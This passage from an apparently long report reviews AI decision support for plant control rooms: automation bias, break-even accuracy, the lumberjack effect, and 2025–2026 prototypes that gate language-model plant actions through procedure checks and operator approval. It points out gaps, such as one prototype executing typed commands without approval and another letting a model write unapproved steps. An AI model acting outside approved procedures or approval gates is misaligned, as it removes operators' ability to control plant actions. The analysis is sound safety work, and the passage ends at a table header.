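The researchers call the time to the first control step "reaction time" and the time to the main adjustment "response time". Their table gives no unit, but the values are probably in seconds, since each run lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

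| Fault and measure | Without advice | With advice | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control, reaction time | 276 | 107 | 169 | Below 0.005 |
| Pressure control, response time | 339 | 259 | 80 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply, reaction time | 267 | 63 | 203 | Below 0.005 |
| Nitrogen supply, response time | 361 | 155 | 207 | Below 0.005 |
| Overheating, reaction time | 190 | 117 | 73 | 0.14 |
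| Overheating, response time | 788 | 680 | 108 | 0.08 |

Advice helped most in the nitrogen-supply fault, where participants completed the main adjustment almost three and a half minutes sooner. In the pressure-control fault, they took the first step 169 seconds sooner but were only 80 seconds ahead by the main adjustment, so a trial that recorded only the first step would have reported about twice the benefit. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list this fault among those with significant time differences, but the 80-second difference is not significant at their 5 per cent threshold.

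In the pressure-control fault, reaction times also varied more among participants with advice. The standard deviation was 131 seconds with advice, larger than the average of 107 seconds, and 46 seconds without it. Some participants with advice were probably much slower than the average. Since a time-critical action fails when slow crews finish too late, this wider spread could cancel part of the gain.

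Some of the time saved may have come from earlier warning rather than faster decisions. Abbas and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment, explain that the software could show the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm came on. Participants without it had to wait for the alarm or notice the falling pressure themselves. This gain is real, but it depends on the software detecting the fault early, and a simpler predictive alarm might achieve some of it.

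The suggestions were also shorter than the ordinary procedures because they left out most of the troubleshooting. In the eye-tracking data, participants with advice looked more at the suggestion box and the controls than at the procedures. This explains how they could act sooner and why they might have understood less of what was happening.

The results for the overheating fault are harder to interpret, and none of the differences was significant. In the alarm-filter comparison, "response time" for this fault meant the time before the participant lost control of the temperature, so a longer time was better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, the advice group lost control sooner. Abbas and colleagues define response time as the time to the last relevant control action, which would make a shorter time look better. They also observe that participants with AI support had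 difficulty recovering the plant and following the recommended setting precisely during the flood.

In this plant, the alarm filter showed a benefit only in the flood, while the advice showed a clear benefit only in the two tank faults. The groups compared were small and made up of different people, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. But it makes sense, because advice is easiest to follow when the operator has one problem and a short list of steps.

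### Workload and situation awareness

The published accounts disagree about what else the advice did.

| Outcome | Mietkiewicz and colleagues | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance score | Better with advice | Better without advice |
| Whether the plant recovered | Not compared separately | About the same in both groups |
| Self-rated workload | Total not significantly lower; frustration lower | Lower with advice |
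| Situation awareness | Lower when asked during the run; no significant difference when self-rated afterwards | Abstract: higher with advice; results: lower |

The disagreement comes partly from differences in analysis. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the groups fault by fault and scored overall performance by how quickly participants cleared the low-pressure alarm. Abbas and colleagues averaged each person's results across all three faults, which can hide a benefit that appears in only two of them. But both accounts base their overall scores on recovery time and still differ on which group performed better. The individual times are better evidence than either overall score.

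Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that advice reduced workload, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The overall questionnaire score did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was clearly lower with advice. Average heart rate was also lower, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another), and only 31 people provided data. Abbas and colleagues report that participants also tended to rate the software as an additional workload. The advice may have made the task less unpleasant without reducing the workload much.

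The evidence for reduced situation awareness is stronger. The researchers asked participants questions during each run about the plant's current state, what would happen next and how they saw the situation. Participants with advice scored significantly lower on monitoring, intervention and the combined index, while the difference in planning was not significant. In questionnaires after each run, the groups rated their own awareness about equally. The questions during the run are probably the better measure, because people may not realize they have missed something.

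Abbas and colleagues nevertheless wrongly list increased situation awareness among the findings in their abstract. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, repeats the error in its abstract but warns of reduced awareness in its introduction.

Lower awareness does little immediate harm if the advice is right and the event ends there. It matters more if the advice is wrong or another fault follows, because the operator then has to take over with a poorer understanding of the plant's condition. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using such advice when operators don't have time to work through the ordinary procedures, and encouraging them to use the procedures when they do. That fits the illustrative budget, in which an adviser helped most when unaided crews often ran out of time. But operators would need a clear rule for when to switch,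 or they would spend time deciding which method to use.

Abbas and colleagues found that some participants looked only at the AI's suggestions, some relied on the screen procedures, and others checked one against the other. People who trusted the software more tended to react faster, while those who thought checking the advice was important opened more process displays. These are correlations in a group of about 25, so they cannot show that trust made people faster. They do suggest that the average time with advice depends on how many users check it, and a plant that trained every operator to check might save less time.

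*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the wider experiment, participants with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did, including those with AI support. These ratings are weak evidence about speed, but they give no sign that participants saw AI as an obvious improvement on paper.

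### From students to licensed crews

A total of three licensed crews used the Idaho system in two simulator studies, described in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017). By then the system worked with fault-detection software from Argonne National Laboratory. The findings are mainly operators' comments on features such as the layout, trend displays and fault warnings. One problem was cognitive tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one source of information and overlook others. The eye trackers and awareness questions showed a similar problem in the chemical plant, so experience may not fully protect operators from it. Three crews are too few to estimate how often tunnelling happens or how much time the advice saves.

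Such comparisons also need to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the screen it appears on. In an Idaho National Laboratory study of turbine controls, operators completed a startup several minutes faster with digital displays than with analogue controls. If a plant installs new screens and AI advice together, a before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute to the AI the time saved by the screens. The formaldehyde experiment avoided this problem because both groups had the same on-screen procedures and only one had the suggestion box.

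Student results can still be useful for nuclear work. The NRC ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, and a later test of formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator further validated the findings. Students may therefore be good enough for comparing how people read a display or carry out a simple instruction. They are less suitable for estimating how many minutes advice would save, because that depends on how quickly people work without it.

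AI advice can probably save experienced crews less time in familiar events. Without advice, the students took about four and a half minutes on average to take the first step in each tank fault. At Halden, licensed crews typically tripped the reactor within one to three minutes of the first alarm of a tube rupture. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but advice cannot save a crew more time than the step already takes.

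A student who accepts a suggestion can act on it at once, whereas a nuclear control room crew divides the work. One person may read the advice while another follows the procedure and the supervisor decides which to act on. This may add time for discussion, but it also gives the crew more chances to notice a mistake. The student experiments measured neither effect.

A more serious limitation is that Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested their software on the same three faults they had built it around. For the overheating fault, they considered a model of the whole process infeasible and made a smaller one for that event alone. The advice was therefore mainly correct by design. That is appropriate for testing whether good advice can help, but it means the experiment cannot show how often the advice would be good in a working plant.

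Adding participants does not test the software on more faults. If 21 people each handle the same three faults with advice, there are 63 runs but only three faults for the software to diagnose. Even if those faults were a random sample and the software diagnosed all three correctly, its accuracy could still be as low as 37 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.37³ is about 0.05). To support an accuracy of at least 95 per cent in the same way, the software would have to diagnose 59 different faults without an error.

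Accidents can also involve several faults at once, as in the harder Halden exercise. Good advice could save licensed crews the most time in such events, but neither the procedure-identification study nor the chemical-plant experiment included one with multiple faults.

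## When the advice is wrong, late or missing

The advice in the chemical-plant experiment was mostly right by design. In a working plant, an automated adviser will sometimes identify the wrong fault or miss a real one, and the operators may not notice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without adequate checking, which leads people to act on wrong advice or to leave a problem alone because the system did not report it.

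### What each error costs in minutes

If an adviser names the wrong steam generator after a tube rupture, a crew that follows the advice isolates a healthy generator while the damaged one keeps filling. In the simple Halden exercise, the isolation took crews about five minutes. If the crew needs two more minutes to notice that the level in the other generator is still rising, and another to reverse the mistaken isolation, they lose eight minutes before they start to isolate the damaged one. A crew that would have finished in the median time of 15 minutes would then finish in 23, three minutes past the limit.

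The two minutes for noticing is the least certain figure in that sum. A crew that believes it has dealt with the leak can explain away a reading that doesn't fit for a while. Reversing the mistake may also take longer than a minute if the procedures do not let the crew go straight back, as at Palo Verde in 1993.

When operators overlook a problem, they have nothing to undo and lose only the time between when they would have noticed it unaided and when they do. But an overlooked fault may give no sign until it has become much worse, while a wrong action usually has visible effects. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators worked for almost an hour and a half without realising that their alarms had stopped.

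### The founding experiments

Psychologists measured both errors in the 1990s, using a simulated flying task. In *Automation*, Skitka reports the data behind an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to each of 100 events on the gauges or the map, spread over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

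Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
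| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall, but students who had it missed about 40 per cent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. They did so even though they guessed, on average, that only 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94. Telling operators that software is fallible is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent these errors.

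Two features of the task limit how far its results apply to a control room. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who would have noticed after 15 counted as having missed it. When the plant allows 20 minutes, a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter. The gauges were also never wrong, which made it easy to tell who was right. The crew at Palo Verde would have gone wrong if they had always believed their instruments.

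Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline-type scenarios with similar automation failures to pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers also tried imposing accountability, but this had no significant effect. The pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared, which is a reason not to rely on operators' own accounts of what they checked.

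Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes research in which pilots shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. People's stated intentions are thus a poor guide to what they will do when the advice appears.

### How accurate the advice has to be

An adviser breaks even when the gains from its good advice equal the losses from its bad advice. If correct advice raises the success rate by G and wrong advice lowers it by L, then

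break-even accuracy = L / (G + L)

In Skitka's experiment, the aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy was therefore about 80 per cent (52 / 65). This assumes people would trust a less accurate aid just as much, but they would probably trust it somewhat less, which would reduce both the gain (G) and the loss (L).

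The best-known estimate of the break-even point is lower, near 70 per cent. It comes from a 2007 analysis in which Wickens and Dixon combined the results of experiments on imperfect aids. They included only experiments in which users could see the raw data and had reason to know that the aid made mistakes, so the estimate does not cover a system that hides the raw data.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. From 12 studies, they estimated 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 72. That interval includes the popular figure of 70 per cent, but it is wide enough to include many others. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found a compatible pattern in a simple detection task. Aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent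 of the time improved performance, but one that was right 60 per cent of the time did not.

The definition of accuracy also matters. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Its accuracy was above the whole confidence interval when they gave it credit for the many harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the whole interval when they didn't. An alarm adviser could look excellent in the same way, because most hours in a plant are uneventful.

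The figure of 70 or 80 per cent comes from experiments that counted correct responses, and it is not a suitable target for a time-critical safety action. In the worked time budget, where wrong advice used up nearly all the spare time, the break-even accuracy was about 96 per cent. It was that high because, when unaided crews already succeed almost every time, G in the formula is tiny and L can be very large.

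### Doctors with AI advice

Stein reviews the most controlled recent evidence on professionals, which comes from medicine. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With these results, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of 72 to 80 per cent, close to the figure from Skitka's students.

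That agreement is partly luck, since the tasks had little in common and the biased model was wrong in a particular way. But in both cases, wrong advice hurt more than right advice helped. For the clinicians it hurt about three times as much, and they had no patient deteriorating in front of them while they decided.

In another study, junior doctors read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers made the computer's reading wrong. Across several such studies, clinicians who saw the advice changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. Stein notes that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make both errors. Licensed operators would probably follow wrong advice less often than students do, but these figures can't be used to estimate how much less.

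None of those clinicians had to act within a strict time limit, as a reactor crew would. The evidence on decisions under that kind of time pressure comes mostly from accidents. In 2003, crews of the US Patriot missile system in Iraq fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, and three people died. Stein cites an analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the classification, which the crews' training had encouraged by putting too little weight on independent checks. The crews had less than a minute to decide, so they could hardly have checked much. The case supports the worry about time pressure, but it provides no error rate, because nobody counted how often other crews rejected a wrong classification.

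### Advice that arrives late

A correct AI diagnosis can still slow a crew down if it arrives too late. Suppose a crew needs four minutes to diagnose a fault alone and 45 seconds to read and check the AI's answer. If the crew keeps working while it waits, the answer saves time only if it appears within three and a quarter minutes. If it appears at three and a half minutes and the crew stops to check it, the diagnosis takes 15 seconds longer than it would have without AI.

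Waiting is worse, because a crew that starts its own diagnosis only when the software stops without an answer after three minutes will finish after seven. A countdown like the Idaho prototype's could help if it clearly showed how long the software would need, and if training taught crews to carry on without it.

Late advice can also be out of date. A recommended flow that suited the plant two minutes ago may be wrong now, particularly if the crew has already acted. Or the advice may contradict an action the crew has just begun, leaving them with two instructions and little time, as happened to pilots over Überlingen in 2002. Showing the time of the readings beside each recommendation would add almost no reading time and would let operators discard stale advice, but it would not help them choose between two current instructions.

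### When the system stops working

An adviser that is plainly out of service before an event begins does little harm, as long as the crew remembers how to work without it. A failure partway through the event is more serious. In the illustrative budget, unaided crews need 13 minutes on average and have 20. If the adviser fails after six minutes and the work done by then is useless, the crew takes 19 minutes on average and finishes late in about 39 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per cent for a crew that never had an adviser.

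That assumption is pessimistic, because a crew that has followed the plant's readings will remember some of what it learned. How much depends on what the crew was doing while the adviser worked. In the chemical-plant experiment, people with advice had lower situation awareness, which suggests that the crew may not remember much.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is the usual example of a sudden loss of automation. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not carry out the manual recovery the aircraft needed. Stein warns against reducing the accident to automation bias. The accident is also an imperfect model for the failure of an adviser, because the autopilot had been flying the aircraft. When an adviser fails, the operators lose its help but still control the plant, and the controls stay as they left them.

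### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect a system's failure to do more damage the more work the system had taken over. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the tree in slides from NASA ("the higher it stands, the harder it falls"). Researchers call the amount of work taken over the degree of automation. It is low for software that only gathers and sorts information, higher for software that makes a diagnosis, and higher still for software that chooses the action or carries it out.

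The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises its results. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned. But they had poorer situation awareness, and they performed worse when the system failed.

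The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. The second figure comes from nine experiments, five of which showed harm. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The analysts counted only whether a difference was statistically significant, so the results show the direction of an effect but not its size in seconds or minutes.

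The harm was greatest in experiments that compared systems that help people analyse information with systems that choose an action for them. In those experiments, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. This is a reason to be cautious about AI advice that gives direct instructions, but not a strong argument for offering a diagnosis instead, because the figure seems to come from only two experiments.

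Jamieson and Skraaning had meanwhile questioned, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whether results from such simple tasks should guide the design of complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. The crews used versions of a computerised procedure system that ranged from manual work to a high degree of automation. During the test, a relief valve in the simulated plant stuck open.

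More automation did not significantly change how well the crews dealt with the valve, and it did not reduce their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, because the valve had failed and the procedure system was still working. Even a highly automated procedure system might well help a crew handle a fault in the plant if the system works correctly. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to switch the system off or make it recommend wrong steps. They had also not measured routine performance, and with eight crews they might have missed a real difference.

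The reply also disputes the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the work as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning have since defended their study. They reran the analysis with two more scenarios, which gave it more statistical power, and again found no significant effect on performance or response time. They add that operators' opinions may reflect unfamiliarity with a new system. They also argue that if a model is meant to hold everywhere, its predicted effects should appear in realistic work.

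The reply seems right on its central point. A stuck valve tests whether automated procedures get in the way when the plant fails, and encouragingly, they apparently did not. It cannot show what happens when the procedures themselves are wrong. The larger data set addresses some of the concern about statistical power, but no number of extra runs with a working system would show the effect of wrong procedures.

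The meta-analysis has the opposite weakness. Its systems did fail, but the people using them were mostly students who had practised only briefly and had no colleagues, procedures or independent displays to fall back on. The lumberjack effect is therefore well supported by laboratory studies, but it is still unproven in control rooms. A plant considering an AI adviser needs to know how licensed crews in a realistic simulator perform when the adviser is wrong, and neither side has produced that evidence. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that the effect occurs.

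### Showing confidence

The remedy that adds the least delay is to display the software's confidence level as a percentage. A percentage takes about a second to read at normal reading speed. An operator who sees 60 per cent should check more carefully than one who sees 99.

People make poor use of an aid's stated certainty, however. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty on each trial. People combined the aid's judgements with their own about as efficiently as the least efficient strategy the researchers modelled, while pairs of human partners combined theirs much more efficiently. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. In every format, performance with the aid stayed far below what was possible.

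People in these experiments trusted good advice too little, whereas Skitka's students followed bad advice too often. These findings are compatible, because someone who usually follows an aid, with little regard for how certain it is, will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. The tasks were simple yes-or-no judgements, so trained operators might do better when given a confidence level for a diagnosis they understand.

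A confidence level must also be correct to be useful. A classifier may assign 95 per cent confidence to the wrong event because the right one is not on its list, which makes the operator less likely to check.

### Explaining the reasons

An explanation takes longer to read and check than a percentage. Bye, citing work by Skraaning and Jamieson, distinguishes between describing the AI's inner workings and giving the grounds for a conclusion, such as the readings that point to a tube rupture. He thinks a formal description of the inner workings is probably impossible. In the control room, an operator can check only the grounds.

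The best test so far, the clinical study with the biased model, is discouraging. Clinicians who saw explanations of the model's answers were still 9.1 points less accurate than without AI, compared with 11.3 points for those who saw no explanations, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Even if that difference is real, the explanations removed only about a fifth of the harm. In the illustrative budget, crews had to reject half of the wrong recommendations just to make up for 45 seconds of reading and checking.

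Better explanations could still help. A nuclear operator can check a stated water level against a gauge in seconds, though a clinician may have no such independent reading. But a designer who relies on explanations to help people catch errors should have to show that they do so when the advice is wrong.

### Holding the advice back

Operators who form their own view before seeing the advice have something to compare it with, but they lose time that the advice was supposed to save. In the chemical plant's two tank faults, people with advice took the first step about three minutes sooner than people without it. Requiring them to diagnose the fault themselves first would probably have removed most of that gain.

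Late advice can cause much less delay when the crew has other work to do in the meantime. In the simple tube rupture, the fastest and slowest crews both named the fault within four minutes but needed more than seven to reach the diagnostic step in the procedure. Having no advice for the first four minutes would have delayed neither crew, provided that the rules required them to follow the procedure to that step anyway.

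Forming an independent view first gives people a reason to question the advice, but some still abandon that view. Some clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, and Stein also reports that pilots followed recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Designers need to know how many more people would have gone wrong if they had seen the advice first, but these studies do not show this.

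### Training people to expect failures

Training takes hours beforehand but need not slow operators during the event, unless it teaches them to check more. In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways to reduce automation bias in 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group also learned about the two errors and how people come to make them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

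The prompt had no effect, and the order to verify did not help significantly. Adding a second person also had no effect, even though both partners were responsible for monitoring. This suggests that control rooms may not be able to rely on a colleague to catch the mistake, although students doing arithmetic as "co-pilots" are a weak stand-in for a trained crew.

Only the training about errors helped, and only with wrong instructions. Students who received it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 in the group with ordinary training, but they missed unannounced events just as often as the others. This makes sense, because people can check an instruction they are given, but to catch a missing one they have to keep watching everything.

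Qing, writing about automated emergency procedures in nuclear plants, repeats a common conclusion that instructions and training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a cut of one third would still be worthwhile. In the illustrative budget, if crews rejected a third of the wrong recommendations without taking any longer, late finishes would fall from 3.1 to 2.3 per cent, below the 2.6 per cent without AI. If the extra checking added 30 seconds to every event, the figure would be 2.8 per cent, slightly worse than without AI.

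Experiencing automation failures seems to reduce the bias more than warnings do. According to Stein, aviation training reduces the bias most when trainees face deliberate automation failures, but does not eliminate it. Alberdi (2009) argues that training and new procedures do not address some causes of apparent over-reliance. An operator who has no time to check the advice, or no independent reading to check it against, will follow wrong advice however good the training was.

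### Can people who only monitor still step in?

All these remedies assume that the operator could do the work unaided. Bye doubts that this will stay true. He asks whether people will be "capable of intervening after a long period of no actions, only monitoring", and whether a generation that has only ever reviewed a machine's work will be able to review it well, but he has no data on either question.

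The evidence on skill loss in the nuclear field is thin. Mena, Babicz and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Proposed Standards and Regulations for Artificial Intelligence*, list it among the industry's concerns and ask how plants will keep operators ready. They point to aviation accidents, including an American Airlines crash in which the crew did not go back to manual radio navigation. Such an accident cannot show whether the crew had lost the skill, had never had it or was too busy to use it. Stein plausibly argues that unused skills fade, but does not measure the loss.

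The lumberjack experiments also leave open whether operators lose their skills when they rely on AI. Participants switched from automated to manual work within a session, so the experiments measured how well people had kept track of the situation, whereas skills fade over months or years. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test the same operators without AI before a plant introduced it and again long afterwards.

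The effect could matter without being large. If lack of practice raised the average unaided time in the illustrative budget from 13 to 15 minutes, crews without the adviser would finish late in 8.3 per cent of cases instead of 2.6. In a comparison made at that point, the adviser would also appear to save four minutes instead of two, although it had not improved.

Besides regular practice without AI, researchers have proposed adaptive automation, which changes how much the system does during a task. For example, it might take over more when the operator is overloaded and hand work back later. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) report that it improved performance and that, in limited research, it seemed to help operators recognise and recover from automation failures. They also found gaps in the NRC's guidance for reviewing such systems, particularly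 on what should trigger a change. A badly chosen trigger could hand work back in the middle of an emergency, when the operator has little time to work out which tasks are now theirs.

Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay alert. This could be an excellent exercise in a training simulator, similar to the deliberate failures that seem to help pilots. It would be hard to defend during a real event, since following wrong advice could use up all the time a crew has to spare.

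## Checking alarms and advice against procedures

Operators often miss wrong advice, so a check that does not depend on their attention would help. Software can compare an adviser's output with the plant's written procedures, both before the plant installs the adviser and while a crew is using it. This comparison can reveal a contradiction, but it cannot show whether the advice or the procedure is right. At Palo Verde in 1993, the diagnostic chart was faulty, and an adviser that agreed with it would have passed the check.

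### What it means for AI and a procedure to agree

Software can follow a procedure in one respect but not in another, for example by naming the right valve but recommending closing it too early. Each kind of mismatch therefore needs its own test. The examples below are invented.

| Test | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Entry conditions and setpoints (the values that trigger an alarm or action) are the same | The software recommends a procedure at a pressure of 120 bar, but the procedure applies only below 110 |
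| Names and units are the same | The software gives a flow in cubic metres an hour, and the procedure gives it in litres a minute |
| Steps come in the same order, with the same hold points (places where the crew must wait for a confirmation) | The software recommends cooling the reactor before the crew has isolated the damaged steam generator |
| The software recommends nothing that the procedure forbids | The software recommends stopping a pump that the procedure requires the crew to keep running |
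| The display shows every alarm that a step tells the operator to check | The alarm filter hides the radiation alarm that decides between two procedures |
| Both use the same revision of the procedure | The plant lowered an alarm limit last month, but the software still uses the old one |

Small mismatches can have large effects. An operator who mistook a recommended flow of 6 cubic metres an hour for 6 litres a minute would set only 6 per cent of that flow.

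Forbidden actions are the hardest to test for, because no procedure mentions everything an operator might do. A checker that allows all unmentioned actions will let through dangerous ones that nobody thought to forbid, but blocking them all may stop the operator from doing something vital.

*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes rules that would make several of these tests easier. When an AI assistant refers to a procedure, it should give the procedure's identifier and revision and separate quotation from interpretation. It should not state that the plant meets an entry condition unless it has just read the relevant instruments, and it should show when it read them. Hildebrandt did not test this design with operators.

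### Checking before the software goes into use

Engineers can compare procedures with software by turning the procedures into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. Some nodes stand for steps, others for the conditions that determine the crew's next step, and others for the valves, instruments and alarms involved. In *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) used such a graph, with 99 nodes and 85 links, to control what a language model could do in a nuclear simulator.

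From the graph, engineers can list the alarms that each step needs and compare them with the alarms that the software hides. Let N be the set of alarms a step needs, and H the set that the software hides when the crew reaches that step. The display passes the test if the two sets have no alarm in common:

N ∩ H = ∅

If engineers wrote the filter's rules, they can compare the alarms each procedure step needs with the alarms the rules hide, without running a simulation. A learned filter has no written list of what it hides, so engineers have to run it on simulated events and record which alarms are missing from the display at each step.

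A long procedure has too many routes for engineers to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no questions can produce more than a million combinations of answers. Engineers can instead test each question's two branches, 40 in total, at least once, but they may miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of answers.

If engineers simulate 300 events, chosen at random from those the plant might face, and find no mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). In practice they can simulate only events that somebody has thought of, so the uncertainty is greater than this figure suggests.

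The graph may also contain errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that its quality and completeness limit what their system can constrain. It takes at least 98 links to connect 99 nodes, so a graph with 85 links must consist of at least 14 separate pieces. This may be harmless, such as when some nodes stand for equipment that no step uses. But a missing link could also separate a step from the alarm it depends on, and the comparison would then find no conflict. Someone who knows the plant should therefore compare the graph with the approved text. That person must also decide how to handle words such as "stable", which software cannot test until someone defines them numerically.

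### A group message that hides the way into a procedure

Suppose a steam pipe breaks and a steam generator tube ruptures at the same time, as in the harder Halden exercise, but the radiation monitors still work. The alarm software identifies the pipe break and replaces 40 alarms with one message, "Steam pipe break". One of the 40 is a radiation alarm on the steam side, which a pipe break alone would not cause.

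Some minutes later, the crew reaches step 19 of procedure E-0 and checks for radiation on the steam side. The group message is accurate but hides the radiation alarm from the main display, so the assisting operator doesn't see it and answers no. The crew continues through E-0 instead of moving to E-3, the procedure for tube ruptures.

The graph would show this problem before any crew encountered it. Step 19 depends on the radiation alarm, which the group message hides, so N and H overlap. The simplest remedy is to exempt from grouping every alarm that determines a branch in an emergency procedure. In this example, the crew would see two messages instead of one, a small drawback compared with hiding the alarm that leads to E-3.

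An alarm may clear before the crew reaches the procedure step that depends on it, as happened at Palo Verde. Engineers would miss this if they checked the display only when the alarm first came on, so they should run the simulation and check the display at the times when fast and slow crews would reach that step. If the alarm may have cleared by then, the display should show that it was on earlier.

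### Checking during an event

Nobody can simulate every event in advance, so researchers are also building checks that run after the AI proposes an action and before anything in the plant changes. In most of the prototypes from 2025 and 2026, the software then operates a simulated plant, which goes further than giving advice. An advisory system could run the same check before its advice appears on the screen.

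Park and colleagues' software reads the state of the simulated plant and finds the current step in the graph. It passes the state, the step and a list of possible actions to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model chooses an action, such as adjusting a valve or moving to the next step, and gives a reason. A separate program then checks the choice and either carries it out or rejects it.

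The software logs every proposal with the procedure step, the plant's condition and the reason for any rejection. For accepted actions, it also records the plant's condition afterwards, so an investigator can retrace what happened. Park and colleagues do not assume that the model's stated reason shows how it made the choice.

In a scripted test, the program rejected a valve setting of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a branch that did not exist in the graph, and the answer "maybe" to a true-or-false question. It also rejected an attempt to trip the reactor, because the current step did not call for a trip. The researchers intended this, but a control room would need an exception. Crews at Halden typically tripped the reactor by hand before they opened an emergency procedure, and a checker that withheld correct advice to trip could delay them. The program also does not yet fully check whether an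 action suits the current step and its purpose, so a permitted action with a valid setting could still be wrong.

An action can follow the procedure and still be impossible, for example because a valve has failed. In *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) add two checks before a language model's plan is carried out. One tests whether the necessary equipment works. The other applies fixed safety limits, such as a maximum core temperature, and then has a language model judge the risk of the whole sequence. If a step fails either check, the software replaces it or inserts other steps before it, and the new plan must pass both checks again.

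The replacement steps normally draw on the operating manuals, but if the software finds nothing relevant there, a language model writes a step itself. This defeats much of the purpose of having approved procedures, because neither the feasibility check nor the safety check compares the new step with one. The model that judges the risk may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the plan. In a control room, it would be safer for the software to report that it found no approved step.

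The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's prototypes also request the operator's approval. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) describes the earlier one. A monitor raises an alert if a control rod drops too low or the reactor's power rises too high, and a language model explains the problem and proposes a plan. The software then classifies the operator's reply as approval, refusal or a question, and acts only on approval.

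This safeguard applies only to plans that begin with an alert. If the operator types a command instead, the prototype executes the plan without requiring approval, even if the model has misinterpreted the command. The prototype also handles only one incident at a time, so it may delay or miss a new alert while it is acting. It has no separate stage to confirm that an action worked.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) bases its check on how likely the operator is to make a mistake. The software, developed at Tsinghua University in China, links each procedure step to the screens and buttons the operator would use. It then simulates how long the operator would take and estimates the chance of an error. If the risk is too high, the software can only make suggestions, and the operator has to approve any action. The links to the procedure should help keep the suggestions relevant, but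 the final check does not test whether the advice agrees with the procedure.

| Prototype | What the researchers ran | People who took part | Times reported |
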